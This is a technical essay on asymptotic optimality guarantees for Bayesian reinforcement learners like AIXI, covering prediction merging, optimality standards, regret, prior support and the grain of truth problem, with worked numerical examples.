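# Asymptotic guarantees for model-based reinforcement learners and what they imply for practical systems

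## Bayesian agents that learn a model and plan with it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A model-based learner builds a model that predicts what each action leads to, then plans with it. Since about 2000, a small group of theorists, beginning with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has studied an idealised model-based learner that has unlimited computing power and weighs rival explanations of its world by Bayes' rule. They have proved asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems about what happens as the agent's experience grows without bound. Many concern capability, showing that the agent ends up acting about as well as any agent could. A few concern safety. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that an ideal agent's own planning triggers no event of a certain simple kind until a trusted mentor has triggered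 it.

The ideal also appears in arguments about systems that people are building or hope to build. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat Hutter's agent as the upper limit of machine intelligence. They find some support in the theory for the conjecture that present training methods can achieve a great deal, but acknowledge that a significant gap between theory and practice remains. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue for the safety of a proposed system that is trained to match a Bayesian posterior and gets closer to it with more computing.

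Whether a theorem about the ideal agent applies to a real system depends on what the theorem guarantees, whether the agent's initial assumptions allow for the true environment, how the agent explores, and whether it can recover from its mistakes. It also depends on what the agent comes to pursue, what any safety proof assumes, and how much computation and time the ideal agent needs. Tests on simplified versions provide some evidence. All of these checks refer to the same construction.

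### Actions, rewards and value

At each time step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. Leike's 2016 thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks for a predefined goal.

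A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from the history so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. Both rules can depend on the entire history. The theory usually assumes finitely many actions and observations, and rewards between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and can influence it only by acting. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program playing chess or Go but often untrue of a machine that is itself part of the world.

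An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the agent discounts: in the commonest scheme, a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h_{<t}$, is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big].$$

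The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the futures that the policy and the environment can produce together. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so an agent certain to receive the maximum reward at every step has value 1. The value excludes rewards already collected.

The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. An agent that ignores everything beyond it misjudges a value by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the horizon is 29 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$, and it stays the same throughout the agent's life. If the reward at step $t$ instead has weight $1/t^2$, the 5% horizon grows with the agent's age. It is roughly $19t$ steps, so an agent at its thousandth step looks about 19,000 steps ahead.

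### Weighing candidate environments

If the agent knew its environment, it would only need to plan, which means finding the policy with the highest value. The hard part is that it does not know its environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observes that unlimited computing power would make playing perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, a problem that is hard even to define properly.

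The Bayesian answer starts from a model class, which is a set of candidate environments. Each candidate $\nu$ has a prior weight $w(\nu)$, the probability that the agent gives it before any experience. The mixture, written $\xi$, is the average of all the candidates under these weights. After a history, Bayes' rule revises them:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(\text{observations and rewards so far, given the actions})}{\xi(\text{observations and rewards so far, given the actions})}.$$

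The revised weights are the posterior. A candidate gains weight if it predicted the results better than the mixture did, and its weight drops to zero permanently if it assigned zero probability to something that then happened. The agent plans as if the whole mixture, not just the candidate with the most weight, were the environment. The policy with the highest value in the mixture is the Bayes-optimal policy.

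A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates, weighted by the posterior. Since every value lies between 0 and 1, a candidate with 1% of the weight can shift the average by at most 0.01, however well or badly the policy would do if that candidate were true.

For example, an agent might face a machine with two buttons, Left and Right, where each press pays 1 or 0. The model class contains two candidates, A and B. Left pays half the time in both, while Right pays 80% of the time in A and 20% in B. The prior weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Under the mixture, the probability that Right pays on the next press is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, compared with 0.5 for Left. An agent that looked only one step ahead would press Left.

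The planner presses Right because a lucky run would be evidence for A and lead to a long stretch at 80%, while an unlucky run loses little reward before the agent switches to Left. Calculated over all possible futures, the value of starting with Right is 0.568, compared with 0.5 for always pressing Left.

Suppose Right yields a reward once and then fails twice. The first reward raises the probability of A to $0.4 \times 0.8 / 0.44$, or 0.727. A reward is four times as likely under A as under B, and a failure is four times as likely under B as under A, so the odds of A go from 2:3 to 8:3, back to 2:3, and then to 1:6.

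| Results from Right so far | Probability of A | Chance that Right pays next | Value of Right now, best play after | Value of Left for ever | Button chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.568 | 0.500 | Right |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.686 | 0.500 | Right |
| 1, 0 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.568 | 0.500 | Right |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.496 | 0.500 | Left |

After the third result, the agent switches permanently to Left, which it now values slightly more than Right. Left gives a reward equally often under both candidates, so pressing it never changes the posterior. If A is true, which has posterior probability 1/7, the agent misses out on an average of 0.3 of a reward per press from then on. This behavior depends strongly on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.4$ the agent never tries Right, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it would keep pressing Right after the same three results.

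### AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, does the same thing with a vastly larger model class: all computable environments, meaning every rule for producing observations and rewards that some computer program can follow. (Strictly, the class is a little wider. It takes in rules whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, and which may stop producing observations altogether.)

The prior weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. AIXI gives an environment $\nu$ of complexity $K(\nu)$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each additional bit of program halves the weight, and an environment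 that needs twenty more bits than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this weighting to Epicurus' advice to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest. Ray Solomonoff combined the two ideas in the 1960s in a theory of prediction, which AIXI extends to choosing actions.

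To choose an action, AIXI considers every sequence of actions and responses out to its horizon. At the last step, it averages over the possible responses to each action and picks the best action. It then uses those results to do the same one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The two-button machine has two actions and two possible responses, so each step multiplies the number of sequences by four, and a 29-step horizon has about $3 \times 10^{17}$. AIXI must do this with a mixture over infinitely many programs, which no computer can do exactly.

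Hutter presented AIXI in 2003 as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Genewein and colleagues make the narrower claim that no agent gets more expected reward on average over all computable environments under this prior, though another agent may do better in any particular environment. Leike proposes reading AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the details of learning and computation, and warns against treating it as a recipe. That reading seems right. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a textbook on the theory.

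### Model-based and model-free learning

Engineers use "model-based" in a less demanding sense. In the usual pipeline, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes it, an agent gathers experience and fits a model of how its surroundings change, often along with estimates of value. It then either searches for good action sequences inside the model or trains a policy on imagined experience. Such an agent learns and plans, but it need not have a prior over all the candidate models or a posterior that still gives weight to the less likely ones, and the proofs about Bayesian agents use both.

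A model-free agent learns good actions directly from the rewards they brought, usually by estimating value, without learning a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the regular form of reinforcement learning. Leike notes that using a model tends to require less data but more computation. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), developers of agents built on large language models first train a predictive model and then improve it by model-free reinforcement learning, which typically uses the predictor only as a starting point for the policy. Such an agent contains something like AIXI's predictor but does not plan with it as AIXI does.

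Two recent results make the division between model-based and model-free agents less sharp. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) constructed an agent that predicts its own future reward instead of its environment. They proved that its value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best attainable, provided that its class of predictors contains the true one. Every earlier agent with a comparable guarantee for general environments had been model-based. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model, and gives an algorithm for recovering that model from the policy. This result links capable model-free systems to model-based theory, but only partially, because a predictive model implicit in a policy need not have prior weights or obey Bayes'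 rule.

Some designers intend to build the Bayesian parts explicitly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) outlines a "Scientist AI" with a world model made of weighted causal hypotheses and a separate inference machine that answers questions from them. Bengio and colleagues analyse this proposal's predictor. The theorems about mixtures apply more directly to this design than to a language-model agent, although the predictor is meant to answer questions while other code pursues goals.

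### Markov, ergodic and general environments

Textbook reinforcement learning mostly studies Markov decision processes. An environment is Markov if the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and the action just taken, so the agent needs no memory. Most Atari games are Markov if the last four screens are treated as one observation. The two-button machine is a "bandit", an even simpler case in which only the action matters. Shopping is not Markov in this sense, because a shopper in the supermarket can't see what is missing from the kitchen at home.

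Textbook results also tend to assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected time, whatever policy it follows. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake. A player who loses at Atari can start the same game again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing further. A weaker condition, called weakly communicating, requires only that *some* policy leads from each state to every other.

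These assumptions allow strong guarantees. For ergodic Markov processes, Leike cites a bound on regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. With $S$ states and $A$ actions to choose from, regret by step $t$ is at most of order $d\,S\sqrt{A\,t}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ stands for how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from one state to another. The average loss per step therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and anyone who knows $S$, $A$ and $d$ can estimate how long it will take to become small.

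AIXI and its relatives make neither assumption. One can still treat each history in a general environment as a state, but then there are infinitely many states and none ever recurs, so the bound is vacuous and the agent cannot learn by averaging over repeated visits to a state. These agents rely instead on their model class. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, Bayesian predictions converge to the truth without any Markov or ergodic condition, even in a world that keeps changing, so long as the true environment is among the candidates with positive weight. This condition, called prior support, ensures that predictions become accurate along the path the agent actually takes, but it doesn't determine how soon that happens or whether the path is a good one.

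## What the theorems promise

Most proofs about ideal agents start from one inequality, which implies that a Bayesian agent's predictions are accurate along its own path. Their conclusions differ in whether they concern predictions or rewards, and in whether they cover the agent's whole life or only its distant future. Several of the optimality guarantees can hold even if the agent never receives any reward.

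### How prediction errors add up

One term of the sum that makes up the mixture $\xi$ is the true environment $\mu$ multiplied by its prior weight $w$, and no term is negative. Writing $e_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ observations and rewards, given the actions, we therefore have

$$\xi(e_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(e_{1:n}).$$

If the true probability of some history is one in a thousand and $w$ is 1%, the mixture gives that history a probability of at least one in 100,000. The same factor $w$ applies to histories of every length. Each time the mixture assigns too low a probability to what happens next, the ratio $\xi/\mu$ shrinks. Since the ratio can never fall below $w$, the mixture can't keep making such underestimates indefinitely.

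To get a bound from this, let the error at step $t$ be

$$d_t=\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\ln\frac{\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two agree, and its unit is the nat. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithms add up:

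$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{\mu(e_{1:n})}{\xi(e_{1:n})}\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The average is over the histories produced by the agent's policy acting in the true environment. Since $n$ does not appear on the right, the bound covers the agent's infinite lifetime.

If $w = 2^{-100}$, the total expected error is at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69 nats. Each step with an error above 0.01 nats adds at least 0.01 nats to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 6,900. The mixture makes an error of roughly 0.01 nats when it gives a fair coin a 57% chance of landing heads.

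The bound also limits wrong guesses. In a deterministic environment, if the mixture's most probable outcome turns out wrong, the mixture had given the true outcome a probability of at most one half, so the ratio $\xi/\mu$ at least halves. With $w = 2^{-100}$, there can be at most 100 such wrong guesses. In a noisy environment, even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would often guess wrong. If that predictor would make 10,000 wrong guesses on average, a bound in Leike's thesis implies that the mixture would average at most about 2,500 more.

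None of this limits *when* the errors come. Suppose the model class has two candidates. In one, a button gives a reward of 1 on every press, and in the other, it does so for a billion presses and then stops. If the second is true and has weight $2^{-100}$, an agent that keeps pressing predicts perfectly for a billion steps and then gives a probability of $2^{-100}$ to what happens next, incurring all 69 nats of loss in a single step. Inspecting the earlier record could not have revealed this, because every prediction in it was correct. Leike notes a general result of this kind for the predictor inside AIXI, whose confidence in the correct continuation of a computable sequence approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

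### From the next step to the whole future

A planner needs more than good one-step predictions, since small errors could accumulate over a long horizon. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 gives a stronger guarantee. For the mixture, it covers every event that could still occur, including events that depend on the whole infinite future, such as "every raven from now on will be black". With probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ give to any such event shrinks to zero as the history grows. Theorists say that the mixture *merges* with the truth.

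The reason is again the ratio $\xi/\mu$. When the true environment generates the data, the expected value of the ratio after the next step equals its present value. A positive quantity with this property converges with probability 1, and here the limit can't be below $w$. Once the ratio has nearly stopped moving, the mixture and the truth must give nearly the same probability to whatever comes next, because any disagreement would move it again. The posterior weight of the true environment is $w$ divided by this ratio, so it also converges, to a number that is above zero but not necessarily 1.

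Merging carries over to values. A value is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so two environments that nearly agree on the probability of every future event nearly agree on the value of the policy in use. Hence, for any policy $\pi$ that the agent follows,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The agent eventually predicts its own performance accurately. Kim and Lee apply the same theorem to the mixture of reward predictors in their model-free agent.

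### Actions the agent never tries

The policy $\pi$ appears in both terms of that formula. This guarantees that predictions merge on-policy, for the actions the agent actually takes, but not that they are accurate off-policy, for the actions it could have taken.

In the two-button machine from the previous section, once the agent has switched to Left for good, its prediction error is zero at every later step, and it values its own policy correctly. But if candidate A is true, the agent is badly wrong about Right, and nothing it does will correct that belief.

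| | Agent's belief | Truth under A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Left pays | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Chance that Right pays | 0.286 | 0.800 |
| Value of the policy in use | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Best attainable value | 0.500 | 0.800 |

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make the same point about AIXI, which learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not the value of the alternatives. The same caution applies when engineers report that a practical system's world model predicts the agent's own logged experience very well, because that evidence is on-policy. A planner compares options and rejects most of them, so a useful test of the model has to include actions the agent avoids.

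### Bayes-optimality and Pareto optimality

We can't expect an agent to follow the best policy for the true environment from the first step, because it doesn't yet know what that environment is. Theorists have therefore proposed several weaker standards.

One guarantee is Bayes-optimality, which means having the highest value in the mixture. If the environment were drawn at random from the prior, no agent could expect more reward than a Bayes-optimal one. The guarantee holds on average over the candidate environments, so the agent may do very badly in any particular one. For example, total failure in an environment with weight $2^{-100}$ barely lowers the agent's value in the mixture.

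AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. It therefore also has the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, because, as Leike shows, that score is the policy's initial value in the mixture. The score therefore depends on the prior. Suppose that in one environment, taking action $a$ first brings reward 1 forever and taking action $b$ first brings reward 0 forever. Under a prior that puts 99.9% of its weight on this environment, every policy that starts with $a$ scores at least 0.999 and every policy that starts with $b$ scores at most 0.001, however well either would do in other environments. Swapping the roles of $a$ and $b$ in that environment reverses the ranking.

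The definition of Pareto optimality avoids this dependence because it contains no weights, but every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter proved the result for all policies in 2015.

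If a rival policy supposedly beats a deterministic policy $\pi$ in the required sense, the two must differ, so there is a first history after which $\pi$ takes some action $\alpha$ and the rival takes another. The proof constructs an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the next action is $\alpha$ and 0 at every later step otherwise. Both policies collect the same rewards until their actions differ, so the rival does worse than $\pi$ in at least this environment of the class. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it needs only one finite history and one action.

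For example, suppose the two-button machine has a third button, Blank, which never pays under A or B. If A and B are the only candidates, always pressing Blank is not Pareto optimal, because always pressing Left does better in both. But the class of all computable environments also contains a machine that always rewards Blank and punishes everything else. Always pressing Blank does best there, so it is Pareto optimal in the larger class. Leike extends the proof to policies that act at random and points out that the constructed environments need only finitely many states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even in much smaller classes. Proving that an agent is Pareto optimal in such a class therefore gives no reason to prefer it to one that ignores all its observations.

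### Optimality in the long run

The remaining standards compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment, but only after it has had time to learn. Let the gap at step $t$ be $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, where $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the best value attainable from the agent's current history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced two versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. In every environment of the class, a *strongly* asymptotically optimal policy's gap must go to zero, while a *weakly* asymptotically optimal policy's average gap over all steps so far must go to zero. The paper covers deterministic environments and policies; in stochastic settings, both conditions must hold with probability 1.

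*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a third version, asymptotic optimality *in mean*, which requires the expected gap at step $t$ to go to zero as $t$ grows. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to requiring that, for any fixed positive size, the chance of a larger gap goes to zero.

Strong optimality implies both of the others, but neither of those implies the other. A machine with two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, is enough to show the second point. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The best attainable value is always 1, and the policies below are deliberately poor.

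One policy presses the bad button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good button at all other steps. At each bad press, the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is at least 0.1. The gap therefore doesn't converge to zero, and the policy is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. But bad presses become increasingly rare, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the gap averaged over time does converge to zero and the policy is weakly optimal.

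Another policy starts a bout of ten bad presses at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. The chance of being in a bout shrinks to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. It is also weakly optimal, but it is not strongly optimal. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so with probability 1 the policy starts infinitely many bouts, and the gap is about 0.61 after the first press of each one.

Suppose instead that the policy makes its random choice only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. At step $2^k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts a bout that lasts until the next power of two. The chance of being in a bout still goes to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But there are still infinitely many bouts, and each one takes up half of all the steps up to its end. The average gap keeps rising back to about one half, so the policy is not weakly optimal.

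Leike and colleagues observe that optimality in mean and weak optimality both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. That may be acceptable if a mistake only loses a few points in a game, but neither standard is very reassuring if a single mistake can do serious harm that the reward doesn't count. Strong optimality would be more reassuring, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy achieves it in all computable environments, for reasons related to exploration.

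Kim and Lee use a relaxed form, strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, which suits agents that never stop making random moves. It requires that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below any margin larger than $\varepsilon$, a tolerance the designer fixes in advance. In their theorem, a tolerance of 0.05 with $\gamma = 0.99$ allows at most one random move in 20,000 steps. The behavior a tolerance permits depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, five consecutive steps without reward reduce value by only 0.049, so an otherwise perfect agent could repeat such a lapse indefinitely, at long intervals, and stay within the guarantee.

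### Learning from somebody else's history

All the long-run standards so far assess the agent on the history it produces itself. *Self-optimisation*, as Kim and Lee define it, uses a history produced by some other policy. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments and a given source of data if its gap goes to zero in every environment in the class as that data accumulates. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimising for a class and a source, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

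The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the posterior-weighted average value over the candidate environments, so it also has the smallest average gap of any policy. The self-optimising policy's average gap goes to zero, so the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. Because the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in that environment must also go to zero.

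The condition is strong. If a person generates the data on the two-button machine by alternating the buttons, the data soon distinguish A from B, a self-optimising policy exists, and the Bayesian agent will choose correctly once it takes over. If the person only presses Left, A and B produce identical data, so no policy can be right in both cases and the theorem does not apply.

Leike calls this theorem a source of great confusion, because its best-known statement was not explicit about where the histories come from. The Bayesian agent is guaranteed to become optimal through its own experience only if its behaviour happens to produce sufficiently informative data, a condition that is easy to miss. The Left-presser shows that this condition may fail. Kim and Lee proved that their model-free agent lacks the self-optimising property. Its predictors learn what reward followed each action under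 the other policy, which can be a poor guide to what would follow under a better one. Two agents with similar guarantees for their own histories can therefore differ sharply when they learn from histories generated by another policy.

### Value starts from the present

These definitions measure every gap from the agent's present history, so they exclude rewards that the agent has already lost or made permanently unattainable. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent which leads itself into a "hell" it can't escape therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

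In the earlier example, the first action determines whether the agent receives reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. An agent that picks wrongly has a gap of 1 at the first step. From the second step on, its value and the best attainable value are both 0, so the gap is 0. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment, even though it will never receive any reward. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

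Regret keeps the account open from the beginning. The regret of a policy after $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big],$$

the expected reward that the best policy for those $m$ steps would have collected, minus what the agent could expect to collect. Nothing is discounted. A guarantee of *sublinear* regret means that $R_m/m$ goes to zero, so that the average loss per step vanishes. The agent that picked wrongly has a regret of 1,000 after 1,000 steps and a million after a million.

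Regret is such a strict criterion that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in general. If the class also contains the mirror-image environment, with the two actions swapped, any fixed first action has a regret of $m$ in one of them, and a coin toss has an expected regret of $m/2$ in both. Discounting can also conflict with low regret. If an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ knows its environment perfectly, it may have to choose between a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and a reward of 0.1 at every later step. The first option has value 0.1 and the second 0.09, so the optimal policy takes the first, and its regret after 1,000 steps is about 99.

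Leike and colleagues proved that if an environment allows recovery from any mistake, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret. The converse is false, because the policy that presses the bad button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, although its gap never vanishes.

The table compares the standards. The entries about the true environment assume that it belongs to the class. None of the guarantees sets a time by which the agent will have learned.

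| Standard | Guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Merging of predictions | Forecasts for the policy in use become accurate, with total expected error of at most $\ln(1/w)$ | Accuracy about untried actions; whether the policy is any good |
| Bayes-optimality | Highest value on average over the candidates, under the chosen prior | Performance in the true environment, especially if its weight is small |
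| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Everything, if the class contains all computable environments |
| Self-optimisation | The gap vanishes on data from a given other policy | Performance on the agent's own data |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap vanishes with probability 1 | Losses while learning; whether the agent is in a trap |
| Strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality | The gap eventually stays within any margin above $\varepsilon$, with probability 1 | The same, plus a permanent loss of up to $\varepsilon$ |
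| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap vanishes | Infinitely many bad mistakes, some possibly very long; traps |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap averaged over time vanishes | Infinitely many bad mistakes, at a vanishing rate; traps |
| Sublinear regret | The average reward lost per step since the start vanishes | Occasional mistakes for ever; unattainable in general if the class contains traps |

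## Does the prior contain the true environment?

Every bound on a Bayesian agent's prediction errors depends on $w$, the prior weight of the true environment. The prior support assumption is that $w > 0$. If $w = 0$, the inequality $\xi \ge w\mu$ reduces to $\xi \ge 0$, which holds for any predictions, and the bound on total error, $\ln(1/w)$, becomes infinite. More experience can't fix this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight, so a weight of zero stays zero.

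The proofs of merging need slightly less than this. Meulemans and colleagues note that predictions still converge if the mixture gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. In the two-button machine, Right pays 80% of the time under candidate A and 20% under B, and B has prior weight 0.6. Suppose that Right really pays 80% of the time for ten presses and 20% from then on. Neither candidate is true, but B makes any run of results at most $4^{10}$ times less likely than the truth does. The mixture therefore predicts at least as well as if the truth had a weight of $0.6/4^{10}$, about $6\times10^{-7}$, and its total expected error stays below 14.4 nats. If Right instead pays half the time forever, the probability of the results under either candidate shrinks towards zero relative to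 their true probability, so no such factor exists.

### All computable environments

The usual way to ensure that the prior contains the true environment is to use AIXI's model class, which includes every computable environment. The prior then contains the true environment if some program, using random bits where necessary, produces the agent's observations and rewards with the right probabilities.

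No prior can cover every conceivable environment, because only countably many candidates (no more than fit on an endless numbered list) can have positive weight if the weights add up to 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this leaves out with infinite sequences of choices between two actions. Each sequence encodes a real number between 0 and 1, and almost all real numbers are uncomputable. The theorems about AIXI therefore make a substantive assumption about the world, that a program could generate whatever reaches the agent.

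That program also has to model everything that will ever affect the agent's observations. A robot's camera images depend on the weather, the traffic and the decisions of people nearby. A program that models the road well but the people badly is a separate candidate with its own weight, and the error bound uses the weight of the program that gets all the probabilities right forever. If the shortest such program is a billion bits long, its weight is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ and the bound on total error is about 690 million nats. The prior gives the true environment positive weight, but an engineer learns almost nothing from the bound about the errors to expect during the robot's working life.

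### Worlds that contain other learners

An agent with limited computing power can't consider every program, and it has particular trouble modeling worlds that contain agents like itself. Suppose its model class consists of all programs 20 bits long, each allowed one millisecond per step. Running all of these roughly one million programs takes about 17 minutes per step. If the world contains a second agent of the same design, simulating that world also takes about 17 minutes per step, so no program in the class can do it within one millisecond unless there is a shortcut for computing the other agent's decisions. A larger class doesn't help, because it makes both agents slower.

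AIXI has the same problem even with unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues explain that AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains another AIXI lies outside its model class, and the convergence theorem does not apply there. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents can't both meet that condition if each is part of the other's environment.

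### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty first. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player holds beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs give positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. They called this condition a grain of truth. It requires each player's prior to include the true environment, which here consists of other learners.

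The hard part is choosing beliefs for all the players at once so that each gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. Suppose Ann and Bob each believe that the other's strategy comes from a certain set. Ann works out her best response to her beliefs about Bob. If that response isn't in the set Bob considers, his beliefs have no grain of truth. We could add it to his set, but that changes his beliefs and perhaps his best response, which may now be a strategy to which Ann gives no weight. Adding that strategy to Ann's set can change her best response in turn, and the same problem can recur. A solution has to be a fixed point, a set of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that set.

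Small fixed points are easy to find. One example uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. The set contains every "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until a chosen round or the other player's first defection, and then defects for ever. One member has no chosen round and never defects first.

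Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and Ann assigns probability $q$ to Bob starting to defect in round 10 and $1-q$ to him never defecting first. If she defects in round 9, she gets 3 and then 1 forever, a discounted total of 12. If she keeps cooperating, her expected total is $20 - 9.9q$. So she defects in round 9 if $q$ is above about 81% and keeps cooperating otherwise. Both plans are grim triggers, so Bob's set already contains them. Leike and colleagues note that the same holds for any prior over the set.

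A best response can fall outside the set if the set also contains tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Ann defects first and Bob then defects too. Ann can't tell whether Bob is following a grim trigger or tit-for-tat, so she may find it worthwhile to cooperate once more to find out. Neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat would cooperate at that point, so her best response is outside the set.

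### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues gave the first solution for a large class, using *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that programs can consult for answers they could not compute. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "is the probability that program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the same oracle.

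This seems to invite a liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the query's threshold $p$, here one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answering at random. Some programs run forever without producing an output, and for these the oracle may divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 in any proportion.

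Now let the model class contain every environment that a program with access to this oracle can generate. The mixture over the class, suitably completed, is itself in the class. To act optimally, the agent has to find out which of two actions, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, has the higher value in the mixture. Approximating the two values ever more closely would never confirm a tie. The agent instead constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

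$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, the answer is yes, and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, which does no harm because the actions are equally good. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore also a program with access to the oracle, and a world that contains it belongs to the class. As Leike points out, it keeps its grain of truth even among Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

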